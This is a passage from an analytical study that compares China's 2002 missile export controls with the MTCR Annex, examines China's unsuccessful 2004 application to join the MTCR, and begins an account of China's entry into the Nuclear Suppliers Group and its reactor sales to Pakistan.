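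The article's wording narrows it in two other ways. The buyer must use the item "directly" in the programme, and the missiles must be of a kind on the control list, which for complete missiles means the 500 kg and 300 km threshold. A part for a smaller missile with a chemical warhead could therefore fall outside the control. *China's Export Controls*, a 2005 article from the Arms Control Association, a Washington non-profit, said that a Chinese administrative law of 2004 did not accept suspicion alone as grounds for blocking an export. Officials who used the catch-all control might therefore break that law.

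In *Beijing's Missile Controls*, Thomas Woodrow, a former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, drew a different conclusion from Article 16. He argued that if even unlisted missile exports now needed state approval, every such export was a sale by the state, and Washington could sanction China itself instead of individual companies. That argument holds for sales the government licensed, but not when a company lied on its application or never applied, both of which the regulations penalize.

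### How close the list comes to the MTCR Annex

Chinese officials have given different accounts of how closely China's list follows the MTCR's. Liu said that China had drawn heavily on the MTCR's experience, added items the regime did not control, and left out a "very limited number" that China did not possess or its experts could not identify. A December 2003 government white paper claimed that China's lists were nearly the same as the regimes'. The foreign ministry's page *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011) said only that China had "borrowed" from the Guidelines and Annex.

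Outside assessments were mostly favourable. The Arms Control Association called China's list and the MTCR's "virtually identical", and NTI's *China Missile Overview* says the Chinese list mostly accords with the MTCR's. *Chinese Missile Technology Control* (Rasmussen 2007), a brief for the Danish Institute for International Studies, reports that representatives of the regime were "largely satisfied" with the list.

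A comparison of the two texts supports NTI's wording better than the Arms Control Association's. China's list is stricter in some places. Part I includes precision tracking systems, vehicles for launching missiles and materials for reducing radar reflection, all of which the MTCR puts in Category II. The MTCR also makes an exception for larger systems containing a Category I item that cannot be removed or copied, and China narrows this exception by requiring that the system be designed for civilian use.

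China's list is looser in other places. The Annex measures both solid- and liquid-fuel rocket engines by total impulse, which is thrust multiplied by burning time, and sets the Category I threshold at 1,100 kilonewton-seconds. China uses the same threshold for solid-fuel engines, but for liquid-fuel engines it uses only thrust, with a threshold of 90 kilonewtons, and covers only engines with storable propellants. A liquid-fuel engine with 50 kilonewtons of thrust that burns for 60 seconds delivers 3,000 kilonewton-seconds, nearly three times the MTCR's threshold, but on its own it would not be in Part I.

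The largest omission is complete missiles and drones that can fly 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far. The MTCR puts them in Category II, but they appear in neither part of China's 2002 missile list. The list of military products that China issued later that year includes rockets, missiles and military aircraft, so such weapons would still need a licence. However, a long-range drone sold as a civilian aircraft might not need one.

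#### A gyroscope under both sets of rules

A gyroscope tells a missile which way it is pointing, and its reading slowly wanders, or drifts. Both lists cover gyroscopes whose drift rate is stable to within half a degree per hour. The effect of such an error on a missile that steers for one minute and flies 300 km is easy to estimate:

0.5° per hour × 1/60 hour ≈ 0.0083° ≈ 0.000145 radians

300,000 m × 0.000145 ≈ 44 m

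With no other source of error, the missile would land about 44 m to one side. With a cheap gyroscope that drifted by 10 degrees per hour, it would miss by about 870 m. The threshold therefore separates instruments good enough for accurate missiles from ordinary ones, although oil drillers and surveyors also buy the better kind.

A Chinese company that wants to sell such a gyroscope to a foreign maker of surveying equipment must submit the certificates and the buyer's guarantee, because the gyroscope is a Part II item. Officials then decide whether they believe them. In an MTCR member state the gyroscope is a Category II item, and officials also judge the sale case by case, but they must weigh the buyer country's missile programme and first consult any member that has already refused the same sale. If they conclude that the gyroscope is meant for a missile that will deliver weapons of mass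 destruction, they apply a strong presumption of denial. The Chinese regulations contain neither the consultation requirement nor the presumption.

The Arms Control Association thought the outcome depended mostly on how officials judged the end use. It found that Chinese officials took a very narrow view of the military uses of dual-use technology, especially when the buyer was in a country such as Iran. Officials who took that view would probably approve the surveying company's order even if both countries used the same list.

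Part II covers ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen in most solid rocket fuel, in particles smaller than 500 micrometres. (The English translation prints "500 mm", evidently a typesetting error.) But Part II does not name sodium perchlorate, from which factories make ammonium perchlorate. Only the catch-all control could cover a shipment of sodium perchlorate, and an exporter could argue that a buyer who must first convert the chemical is not using it "directly" in a missile programme.

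### The missing presumption of denial

The most important difference between the two systems is that the Chinese regulations, unlike the MTCR Guidelines, contain no presumption of denial for exports of complete missiles. They promise "strict control" and require a licence.

As Rasmussen describes them, China's principles for arms sales require that the weapons serve legitimate self-defence, contribute to regional stability and not be intended for interference in another country's affairs. These principles would not necessarily rule out a sale of missiles to Pakistan, because officials could accept the old argument that it would help balance India.

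China also left out the MTCR's ban on exporting missile factories, and instead lists them as ordinary Part I items that the government may license. When a reporter told Liu that Washington wanted China to ban some exports altogether, he replied that "No item contained in the MTCR is prohibited" and that every country decided case by case, which was wrong about missile factories. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) states that the United States prohibits such transfers and that the department rarely approves licences for Category I exports.

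| Subject | MTCR | China's 2002 missile regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and drones able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | Strong presumption of denial | Arms-export licence, with no presumption |
| Factories for making them | Export banned | Arms-export licence |
| Missiles and drones that reach 300 km with a smaller payload | Category II, judged case by case | Not on the missile list |
| Gyroscopes with drift stable to within 0.5° per hour | Category II, judged case by case | Part II, judged case by case |
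| Unlisted goods for missiles | Catch-all required since 2003 | Catch-all, if the buyer's use is "direct" |
| A sale another member has refused | Consultation before approval | No duty to consult |

In China's defence, a government can hold a presumption of denial as policy without writing it into its regulations. The November 2000 pledge is, if anything, firmer than the MTCR's rule, but it covers only ballistic missiles. The lack of a written presumption therefore matters most for cruise missiles and large drones. These are in Part I, but neither the pledge nor the regulations require officials to presume that their export will be denied.

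The United States has narrowed the gap on drones by relaxing its own export policy. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that in September 2025 the State Department again changed its guidance for exports of certain unmanned aircraft. The paper calls for the regime to go further and overcome the presumption of denial altogether. China would find it harder to accept a rule that the regime's most powerful member was relaxing.

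### Who decides on a licence

The agency that oversees the defence industry, now the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND), decides on exports of missiles and other arms. The exporter needs approval for its proposal, then for the signed contract, and finally for the export licence. *Bridging the gap* (Huang, 2012), the most detailed outside account, lists 11 authorised companies, including the China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, which the United States had sanctioned in 1991 over the M-11.

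SASTIND consults the Central Military Commission and the foreign ministry, and the armed forces advise on whether a sale would weaken China's own defences. SASTIND's predecessor could decide for itself whether a sale raised foreign policy questions that called for the foreign ministry's opinion. This gave a lot of power to an agency whose main task was to help the arms industry grow.

The commerce ministry, which took over from the earlier trade ministry in 2003, licenses dual-use items and faces a similar conflict because it also promotes exports. In the mid-2000s its division for sensitive exports had eight to ten staff, many of them recent graduates, while the equivalent American bureau employed several hundred people. The division could call on about 200 outside technical experts and ask embassies to check buyers, but these embassy checks were rare.

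The foreign ministry interprets China's international commitments and advises on individual sales. It used to lead investigations into suspicious exports, but the commerce ministry now leads them. Foreign ministry officials have said that they sometimes advised companies against sales that Chinese rules allowed, because the United States might impose sanctions.

When the agencies disagree, the case moves up the hierarchy, in principle as far as the State Council and the Central Military Commission. According to Huang, the military does not always win. In 2008, for example, the government recalled a controversial arms shipment to Zimbabwe.

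The 2003 white paper listed factors for officials to consider when deciding on dual-use exports, including China's international commitments, regional stability, whether the buyer's country has a programme for weapons of mass destruction, and any links to terrorism. These are close to the factors MTCR members weigh for Category II items, so on paper China filled part of the gap within 16 months, although officials remained free to approve any sale.

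### The British-commissioned comparison

Huang wrote *Bridging the gap* for a British Foreign Office programme against proliferation. The study compares China's regulations, lists and licensing procedures with each of the three regimes that China has not joined, and includes the private views of Chinese officials. It does not compare the lists entry by entry, which limits how far readers can rely on its findings on missiles.

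Huang found the 2002 missile rules relatively comprehensive and in some fields stricter than the MTCR's. Huang also says that they follow the MTCR's "presumption of denial" approach, because every export needs specific approval. This is a mistake, because a presumption of denial means that officials should normally refuse applications, not just that exporters must apply.

China's controls also largely matched the Australia Group's chemical lists and the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of conventional weapons. The main gap was in dual-use goods, where China covered only part of Wassenaar's list. Chinese officials told Huang that a new dual-use list would appear in late 2012, but China did not issue a unified list until 2024.

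Huang considered enforcement the weakest part of the system. Officials had little experience with investigations, usually acted only after a tip from a foreign government, and seemed unwilling to pursue large state-owned companies.

### From the 2020 law to the unified list

China spent years drafting a general export control law, which the Arms Control Association had mentioned as early as 2005. *Recent Changes in Chinese Export Controls* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the coming law as China's first unified one, combining ideas from more than a dozen earlier laws and regulations. The law took effect in December 2020. The *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, in LexisNexis's translation, applies to anything connected with "national security and interests" as well as to non-proliferation. It also lets the government ban exports of a controlled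 item to a particular country.

This widened the purpose of the controls. A study by China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China researchers, describes the law as a shift towards economic statecraft, in which export controls are also a source of leverage. Leverage and non-proliferation can coexist as aims. The study notes that the war in Ukraine has pushed China to control certain drone-related exports, which also serves non-proliferation. But a system with both aims will not necessarily prioritize missile technology.

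*China's Export Controls*, the government's 2021 white paper, says that China "routinely" updates its nuclear lists in line with those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it has joined. On missiles, it says only that China, which has not joined the MTCR, "referred to" that regime's texts when writing its own. An older list of laws from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs suggests a similar difference, giving update years for some of the other control lists but only the original date of 2002 for the missile list. MTCR members have revised the Annex many times since 2002.

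In September 2024 the State Council replaced the separate dual-use rules for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile goods with a single *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items*. The regulation and a unified list of about 700 items took effect on 1 December 2024. The list combined the existing entries without changing what they covered, so gaps in the old missile list would have carried over. The new rules also did not add the missing presumption of denial for complete missiles, because those remain under the arms-export rules.

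The catch-all control became stronger. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the commerce ministry can now have customs hold a suspect shipment. Exporters must report any export under the catch-all control, or any change in the end use, as soon as they learn of it. The duty has no time limit and can apply to past shipments. The 2002 rules placed no such duty on a company that discovered its buyer's real purpose after delivery.

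The regulations also let the ministry control some goods after they have left China, although Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) notes that they do not say how it will use this power. They keep the 45-day review. China still has no list of trusted countries for which exporters can skip some of the procedure, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China to Implement New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations*. This fits Liu's 2002 remark that "No names means all names", since a gyroscope for Germany goes through the same process as one for Iran.

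Changes since then have been smaller. Mondaq's *China Strengthens Export Controls and Proposes New Licensing Rules* lists an updated licence catalogue for 2025 and describes draft measures that would fill in the details of the 2024 regulations.

### The enforcement record

When the 2002 regulations appeared, a State Department spokesman called them a "potentially important step" and said they should be judged by their enforcement and by a real fall in problematic exports. Enforcement is difficult to judge from outside. In 2005 the Arms Control Association found that China published no figures for licence applications, approvals, refusals or uses of the catch-all control. Without refusal figures, outsiders cannot tell whether officials reject most missile applications in practice. If they do, the lack of a presumption of denial matters much less.

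China is known to have published only one penalty for missile-related exports. In May 2004 the commerce ministry announced that it had punished two companies, without naming them. A headline in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, said they had broken the missile export rules, but the Arms Control Association describes them as chemical companies. Both accounts could be right if the companies sold a propellant ingredient. Chinese officials also said in spring 2004 that the police had sent prosecutors two criminal cases over weapons-related exports, but no verdict in either became public.

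Huang counted four or five public penalty cases across all fields by 2012. The latest involved two companies that had discussed arms sales with the Libyan government in 2011. The published cases mostly concerned small and medium-sized companies, while the biggest disputes with Washington involved large state-owned ones. In May 2003, nine months after the regulations took effect, the United States sanctioned NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer, for supplying missile technology to Iran. The sanctions barred U.S. imports from the company, which had been worth more than $100 million a year.

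Published penalties probably understate how much China enforces its export controls. The foreign ministry can send urgent notices to companies and provinces to stop a particular export, even of an unlisted item. In 2003, the authorities acted on American intelligence to intercept a shipment to North Korea of tributyl phosphate, a solvent used to extract plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. The case became known because the US Secretary of State mentioned it in a speech. Unpublicized interceptions prevent individual deliveries but do little to deter other exporters, who never hear of them.

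Practical obstacles, made worse by corruption, explain part of the record. China had 46,000 customs officers in the mid-2000s, but many did not know the export rules, and only about 30 per cent of controlled items had a customs code that would alert an officer to ask for a licence. The Arms Control Association reported that the customs post at Dandong, on the North Korean border, lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles and large containers.

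These obstacles do not explain the reluctance to act against large state-owned companies, which the government can reach without searching lorries. China can also issue strict rules. In September 2013, as Cavazos, Hayes and von Hippel report in *Technical Bulletin #59*, it published a 236-page list of goods that its companies may not sell to North Korea. Its controls on critical minerals are the clearest evidence that it can enforce rules when it chooses. In December 2024 the commerce ministry announced that it would in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which amounts to a presumption of denial.

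## The 2004 application to join the Missile Technology Control Regime

China's membership of the MTCR became a practical question after it published a missile control list in 2002. At their 1998 meeting, the members had repeated an earlier invitation to China, according to NTI. Mariusz Handzlik, the Polish ambassador who chaired the regime in 2002–03, invited it again. In September 2003 the Chinese foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, replied that China was "ready to positively consider applying". China applied a year later, but the members could not agree to let it in.

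### Talks in Paris and Beijing

France supported China's bid from the start, endorsing its membership "at the earliest possible date" when President Hu Jintao visited Paris in January 2004, according to China Daily's *China seeks non-proliferation group status*.

Talks opened in Paris on 10 February. The MTCR's new chair, Carlos Sersale di Cerisano of Argentina, brought 35 diplomats and experts from 15 member countries. Liu Jieyi, who had presented the 2002 regulations to the press, led the Chinese side. Over two days they compared China's missile export rules with the Annex and discussed why the two differed. The chair proposed a second round in Beijing on how China enforced its rules.

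Enforcement was already the main American doubt. Four days before the Paris talks, a State Department official told Kerr and Boese that China had "ongoing problems of enforcement and implementation" (*China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*). A European diplomat said there were "still questions".

China took some steps on enforcement before the second round. In January it issued a licensing catalogue to help customs officers recognise sensitive goods. On 25 May the commerce ministry announced that it had fined two companies, the first time China had made such a punishment public, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2004). The Beijing talks began a week later, so the ministry probably had them in mind.

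The two sides met in Beijing on 1 and 2 June, according to the Indian news site Rediff (2004). China's government later dated the round to May, the month the chair had originally proposed, but Rediff's report is better evidence because it was published the week of the meeting.

#### When China applied

Sources also disagree about the date of the application. The Arms Control Association's 2005 article on China's export controls gives July 2004. In October 2004, Victor Zaborsky wrote in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* that China had not yet officially applied. China's own account, in China Daily's *Full text of White Paper on Arms Control* (2005), gives September 2004.

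China probably applied in September. The July date may come from a speech on 20 July, when Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice foreign minister, told a conference with American officials that "we are willing to sign up". Zaborsky, a researcher at the University of Georgia, mentions an event of 20 September in his article, so he finished it late that month and may not have heard of an application made only days or weeks earlier. By December the government had publicly stated in China Daily's *China's National Defense in 2004* (2004) that it had applied.

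If China did apply in September, the members had at most five weeks to consider the formal application before their annual meeting, although they had been discussing membership with China since February.

### The sanctions of September 2004

In the weeks before that meeting, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies. On 20 September the State Department accused one of them, Xinshidai, of missile proliferation. Xinshidai marketed equipment for many of China's leading state-owned firms. The sanctions barred it for two years from selling to the United States, winning US government contracts or receiving American assistance.

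The United States punished the other seven for dealings with Iran that it did not specify. According to testimony by Peter Rodman (2006), a Pentagon official, the seven included a trading company called LIMMT and the China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which the United States had first sanctioned in 1991 over the M-11.

American officials had also told the press in August that Chinese companies had supplied missile technology to Iran earlier that year, while China was negotiating with the MTCR. The leaks may have come from people who wanted the application to fail, but the CIA later reported that Chinese companies continued to work on missile projects with Iran and Pakistan in 2004, as Rasmussen notes.

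A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Kong Quan, called the sanctions "wrong practices" that would not help cooperation on non-proliferation. The United States was not trying to cut off trade, however. Its earlier missile sanctions on the arms manufacturer NORINCO could have barred imports of many kinds of Chinese government products, including electronics, but the State Department had waived that ban. It extended the waiver on 18 September, two days before it acted against Xinshidai, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

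### Seoul, Madrid and Copenhagen

China sent the United Nations its *Report of China on implementation of United Nations Security Council resolution 1540* on 4 October 2004, two days before the MTCR's 34 members met in Seoul. The report describes China's missile export control list as "basically the same" in scope as the MTCR's.

MTCR members ended their meeting on 8 October without a consensus on China. Their public statement welcomed Bulgaria as a new member and did not mention the Chinese application. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004) quotes an unnamed US official as saying "They're not there yet." According to this official, members doubted that China would live up to the regime's standards on export controls and behaviour.

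When the members met in Madrid in September 2005, they did not take up China's application. American and British officials told the Arms Control Association that members were still concerned about how China was carrying out its promises. Russia and Britain were readier than the United States to acknowledge progress. But all the members agreed that China needed to do much more to block sensitive exports, so even Russia and Britain may have thought it too early to admit China.

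By 2006 the United States openly opposed China's application. On 14 September Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary of state for verification and compliance, testified to a commission that advises Congress on China. Her testimony, *The Administration's Perspective on China's Record on Nonproliferation* (DeSutter 2006), did not discuss the application, but the Arms Control Association's *Missile Control Regime Focuses on Iran, NK* (2006) cites the concerns she raised as the reason Washington still opposed it. The regime's members met in Copenhagen three weeks after she testified and again did not invite China to join.

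### The argument for admission

Zaborsky made the fullest case for letting China in. He thought China's new export rules and its cooperation on North Korea showed a real change of policy, which membership would reinforce and make harder to reverse. He argued that outside the regime, China would have no international constraint on its missile exports and would probably go on selling to countries of concern.

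He also thought the regime's members were courting the wrong applicants. China could supply whole missile programmes. Romania, Malta and Cyprus were waiting to join but exported no missiles, so their membership would add little besides political support.

Zaborsky's most original proposal was to give Chinese companies business with the United States that they could lose. American sanctions had had little effect because most of the companies they hit did no business there. China wanted to launch American satellites again, and it hoped for a place in the International Space Station after putting its first astronaut into orbit in October 2003. It also wanted Washington to recognise it as a market economy, which would help Chinese exporters fight anti-dumping duties. Washington could offer some of this as part of an agreement on membership and threaten to withdraw it if Chinese companies misbehaved.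 Joint space projects would also show American officials how the civilian and military parts of China's rocket industry worked together.

This argument depends more on the benefits offered alongside membership than on membership itself. The United States could have reopened satellite launches to China without admitting it to the MTCR, as it had done in the 1990s, or admitted China and kept the launches closed. Zaborsky himself warned that China might be disappointed. Brazil had joined hoping for space technology, but the United States pressed it to cut back its launch programme. In 1998 the State Department halted Sea Launch, a venture to launch satellites from a floating platform, for a couple of months. It also fined Boeing $10 million for allegedly passing technology improperly to the Russian and Ukrainian partners, although both countries were in the regime.

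A year later, in SpaceNews after the Madrid meeting, Zaborsky was more cautious. He still thought it counterproductive to keep an active missile exporter outside, but he now put better enforcement ahead of membership. He suggested that China publish the names of companies that broke its rules, penalise those under American sanctions if it found them guilty, and let the United States help train and equip its customs officers. Rasmussen reached a similar view in 2007, calling it "unhelpful" to turn China away for its inadequate controls instead of helping it bring them up to standard.

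### The objections

#### Enforcement and repeat offenders

DeSutter's main complaint was that the same companies kept reappearing. She called them "serial proliferators" and said some were state-owned. The United States had repeatedly asked China what it had done about them. China answered that it was monitoring them and acting where appropriate, but the transfers continued. Many of the goods were on China's own control list as well as the MTCR Annex, so the companies were not just exploiting differences between the two.

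DeSutter acknowledged that China had improved its laws and seemed to be enforcing them more. But she thought that repeated exports by the same companies suggested some unwillingness to stop them, not only a shortage of resources. That inference is reasonable for large state-owned firms, which the government could identify and control, but weaker for small traders, because the commerce ministry had so few licensing staff.

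The number of sanctions is only a rough measure of how Chinese companies behaved. Between January 2001 and April 2005 the State Department imposed 115 sanctions on foreign companies for irresponsible exports, 80 of them on Chinese companies. The total depends on how many transfers American intelligence detected and how willing the administration was to act, as well as on what the companies did. It also counts repeat penalties against the same company separately. For dealings with Iran, the Arms Control Association counted 50 sanctions on 25 Chinese companies and other organisations between 2001 and October 2006.

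#### Intelligence and technology

If China joined the members' intelligence exchanges, it might learn what other governments knew about buyers in Iran and Pakistan, and Chinese suppliers could use that information to hide their sales. Zaborsky asked whether the other members would trust China enough to share anything sensitive.

The same information could also help Chinese officials stop a shipment, since they mostly depended on foreign tips. Sharing more intelligence would thus have helped if the government was unable to stop its companies, but would have been risky if it was unwilling, which is the question DeSutter raised. Members could have limited the risk by passing the most sensitive reports only to governments they trusted, but that would have made the regime's meetings less useful.

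American officials also feared that rocket technology sold to China for space launches would improve its nuclear missiles. A congressional committee had reported in 1999 that two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, gave China rocket design information without the required licences after three failed launches. In June 2005 China successfully tested a submarine-launched missile, the JL-2, that could reach parts of the United States from waters near the Chinese coast. Zaborsky wrote that membership would entitle China to easier transfers of rocket technology. The MTCR Guidelines contain no such entitlement, and Brazil's experience suggests that Washington would not have made transfers easier, though membership might have made a refusal harder to defend politically.

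#### Sanctions relief

American missile sanctions generally exempt exports that an MTCR member has authorised. As a member, China could have protected a company from sanctions by licensing the sale, and Washington would have lost some of the use of its main instrument.

The loss would have been smaller than it first appears. The exemption does not cover sales that a company makes without its government's permission. It also would not have prevented most of the September 2004 penalties, because Washington imposed those under a separate law on Iran that allows the President to penalise any foreign supplier. In August 2006 Washington sanctioned two Russian companies, the state arms exporter Rosoboronexport and the aircraft maker Sukhoi, for shipments to Iran, although Russia had been an MTCR member for 11 years.

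#### The veto

Because the regime decides by consensus, China could have blocked new controls as a member. Zaborsky reported fears that a powerful member with a "special opinion" on important questions would damage such a body. China also had a record of interpreting its promises narrowly, and it would have had a say in interpreting the regime's rules.

China's first months in the Nuclear Suppliers Group were somewhat reassuring. Critics had predicted that China would become a "spoiler" there after it joined in May 2004, but Zaborsky found no regrets among the other members 16 months later. That was a short trial, and the group had not yet faced its hardest disputes with China. MTCR members could fail to agree even without China in the group. At Copenhagen in 2006, the United States sought to add some cruise missile technologies to the control list and remove some drone technologies, but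 failed to secure either change.

The veto is still the most serious of these objections, because the members could not have taken it away if China had joined on the strength of good behaviour and then behaved worse. They could still have withheld intelligence from China, and Washington could have gone on refusing it technology and using its other sanctions laws.

### Were the standards the same for everyone?

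Members ask whether an applicant would strengthen non-proliferation, whether its commitment is likely to last, and whether it has effective export controls and enforces them. These are matters of judgement, and no score guarantees admission. In Zaborsky's view, admission had become a process of political and commercial bargaining by 2004.

Russia is the member whose record is hardest to reconcile with China's exclusion. It joined in 1995, which gave it a vote in the regime, and Ukraine followed in 1998. Both had inherited much of the Soviet missile industry, and neither fully shared the founders' outlook. In August 2005 the State Department reported that Russian organisations were supplying missile-related technology to China, India, Iran and other countries, and said that this "continuing pattern" called into serious question Russia's ability to control missile proliferation. A year later,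 DeSutter made a very similar criticism of China, which had been unable to join.

The United States could answer that Russia's record showed the danger of admitting a country too early. That would be a good reason for stricter standards in 2004 than in 1995, but it would not show that China was treated the same as Russia.

Ten other countries also failed to gain admission at Seoul, including Romania, Kazakhstan and Slovenia. By the Copenhagen meeting there were 11 other applicants: Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Libya, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Seven of them had joined the European Union in May 2004, and most were unlikely to export missiles. After Bulgaria's entry in 2004, the regime admitted no new members for 12 years. At the 2011 meeting, the members again failed to agree on admitting anyone.

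The failure of the other applicants is evidence that the regime did not turn China away simply because it was China. It does not prove that the members applied one standard to all, because they can hardly have had the same worries about Malta as about China. More likely, there was a particular objection to China, and the members were also finding it hard to agree on admitting anybody. Even if the United States had dropped its opposition in 2005, some other disagreement might have kept China waiting along with Slovenia.

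### Chinese opinion after the refusal

Chinese interest in export controls continued after the refusal. Bondaz and colleagues describe a debate among Chinese legal and economic specialists between 2006 and 2013, in which many academics called for stricter rules at home. Xu Nengwu of the National University of Defense Technology and Jin Saimei of Wuhan University argued that weak export controls made it harder for China to manage its own technology and win international acceptance. Cai Gaoqiang and Gao Yang of Xiangtan University wanted China to learn from the European Union's rules on dual-use goods.

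Other writers became more critical of the MTCR. In 2012 Ren Yuanzhe of China Foreign Affairs University wrote that it mainly served Western developed countries, "especially the United States". In 2016 Bin Lin of Beijing Normal University questioned its legitimacy and called for changes to its structure. Bondaz and colleagues conclude that the failed application increased Chinese cynicism, and that Beijing sees the regime as a cartel of industrialised countries that holds back developing countries' technology.

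The link to the refusal is weaker than this suggests. Bondaz and colleagues cite a 1994 article for the cartel view, ten years before China applied, and Hua Di had made much the same complaint in 1991. Ren was writing while other academics were still arguing for stricter controls, so opinion did not simply move from hope to resentment. The refusal probably strengthened an old criticism and weakened the case for joining.

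Official policy was also mixed from an early stage, with China asking to join the MTCR, an exclusive group, while arguing for a universal alternative. The government reported its application in its white paper of September 2005, published two weeks before the Madrid meeting. As Rasmussen notes, the same paper called for a "fair and non-discriminatory" missile agreement that all countries could accept.

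China's votes at the United Nations on the Hague Code of Conduct are weak evidence that the MTCR's refusal cooled its attitude to missile controls. Under the code, a voluntary agreement of 2002, states report each year on their missile policies and give notice of launches. China never joined it, but voted for General Assembly resolutions supporting it in 2004, 2005 and 2008. It has abstained since 2010, a change that came six years after the refusal in Seoul. Bondaz and colleagues explain China's distance from the code mainly by its wish to keep its own missile forces secret.

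### The application today

China has apparently never withdrawn its application. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2010) still listed China as having formally applied. In October 2019 Fu Cong, the head of the ministry's arms control department, met the regime's chair, Dell Higgie of New Zealand. The ministry published only a short, factual summary of the meeting.

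The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in December 2021 that China and the regime had held five rounds of dialogue, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *China and the MTCR* (2021). If the five include the talks in Paris and Beijing, only three more took place in the next 17 years.

There is little sign that anyone is reviewing the application, although it may formally still be under review. NTI lists it that way on a page it stopped updating in April 2026.

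China could also have sought formal adherent status, as four of the countries turned away in 2006 have done. But it would have had to accept every later addition to the Annex without a vote, and a government that objects to rules written by others has reason to refuse that.

#### India's vote

India's path differed from China's. It announced in 2005 that it would apply the Guidelines unilaterally, and the members welcomed this at the Madrid meeting where they passed over China's application. In November 2010, President Barack Obama declared American support for Indian membership.

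India's entry in June 2016 showed that the regime could still admit a major missile power if Washington wanted it and the last objector, in this case Italy, accepted a deal. It also gave India a veto over China's admission. Much of the case against China concerned its help to Pakistan's missile programme, whose missiles are meant to deter India. An Indian government would have good security reasons to refuse, and could cite the regime's own criteria.

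India can also bargain with its veto, because it wants to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China has a vote. The two governments could conceivably agree to admit each other, but each would be helping a rival into a group that the rival could then obstruct. In 2004 China mainly had to persuade Washington, but today it would also have to persuade New Delhi, along with all the other members.

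### Did refusal make Chinese conduct worse?

Zaborsky predicted that exclusion would encourage China to go on selling missile technology. The sales continued, but they had also been going on before the Seoul meeting. The CIA reported Chinese help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran in the second half of 2003, when China was preparing to open talks, and similar help in 2004, while the application was under discussion. In 2006 DeSutter described further help of this kind, and Rodman testified that the China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation had sold MTCR-controlled goods to Iranian missile organisations within the previous two years. These reports do not show a clear change after October 2004.

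The sales during 2004 suggest that the prospect of membership was not a strong restraint. China had more reason to control its companies that year than at almost any other time, so either the government could not do so or it did not think membership worth the effort. After new sanctions in December 2004, NORINCO offered to set up an internal compliance programme if the United States lifted them. Washington refused. The Arms Control Association took the offer as a sign that Chinese exporters still treated compliance as something to bargain with.

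China did not weaken its laws either. It kept its 2002 regulations and later added the export control law of 2020 and the dual-use rules of 2024. If its exclusion did any harm, it was probably by preventing further improvements. At Seoul the members agreed to control precision ball bearings used in liquid-fuel missile engines. As a member, China would have had to add them to its control list and adopt every later revision of the Annex, whereas as a non-member it could choose whether to do so.

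The fines of May 2004 are the best evidence that the application itself had some effect. China announced them a week before talks on enforcement, and it is not known to have published another penalty for missile-related exports since. Zaborsky and others were asking for this kind of publicity, and China seems to have stopped providing it once it had little to gain. But this is a single case, and China did publish a few penalties in other fields.

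DeSutter argued instead that China improved only under pressure. She pointed out that its commitments of 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000 and its regulations of 2002 had all followed actual or threatened sanctions. But by her own account, Chinese companies went on to make the transfers that the commitments were meant to stop. Pressure had produced promises and laws but not reliable compliance, and nobody tested whether membership would have worked better.

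China's licensing records could show much more about whether the refusal did harm. If officials rejected fewer applications to export missile parts to Iran and Pakistan after October 2004, while the goods and buyers stayed similar, that would be a sign that it did, but China has published no such figures. Contract dates would also help, because a delivery in 2005 under a 2002 contract cannot be a reaction to the refusal in Seoul, but they are rarely available for the known deliveries. Interviews with Chinese officials, like those Medeiros conducted about the 1990s, could establish whether anyone in Beijing argued for looser controls because the application had failed.

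On the present evidence, the refusal did not noticeably worsen what Chinese companies exported. The members probably lost some influence over China's control list and some openness about enforcement, but they kept China from gaining a permanent veto.

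## A regime China did join: the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the reactors in Pakistan

The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China in May 2004, a little over four months before the missile regime failed to agree on China's application. China has been a member for more than 22 years, so its conduct inside a regime can be compared with its conduct outside the others. The main test of its conduct as a member has been its sale of power reactors to Pakistan. State-owned companies supply the reactors, state loans finance them, and construction takes years in full public view, so the government could not have overlooked these exports as it might overlook a small trader's.

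### How China got in

In 1995 the United States asked China to join either the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Zangger Committee, a smaller body that interprets the export rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). China was then supplying Pakistan with a power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab province. Only the group's rules barred such sales, so China chose the committee, which it joined in 1997. John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, gave this account on 18 May 2004 at a House Committee on International Relations hearing, *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*

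By 2002 Chinese officials were asking how the group treated contracts that a country had signed before joining. They asked again in Vienna in autumn 2003, which Wolf took as a sure sign that China meant to apply. China applied on 26 January 2004 and promised to follow the group's guidelines and control lists once it was a member.

According to Kan, China signed a contract on 5 May to build a second reactor at Chashma. (The Arms Control Association's *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group* gives the date as 4 May.) The group admitted China on 28 May, together with Estonia, Lithuania and Malta.

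Several members of Congress had noticed the timing. At the hearing, Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, warned against "Chinese fine print" and said China might later present further sales as "follow on contracts". He wanted the exact scope of the Pakistani contract in writing. Another Democrat, Gary Ackerman, asked whether Wolf had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and did not know of anyone who had asked for it. The State Department had asked China only for full information about the project.

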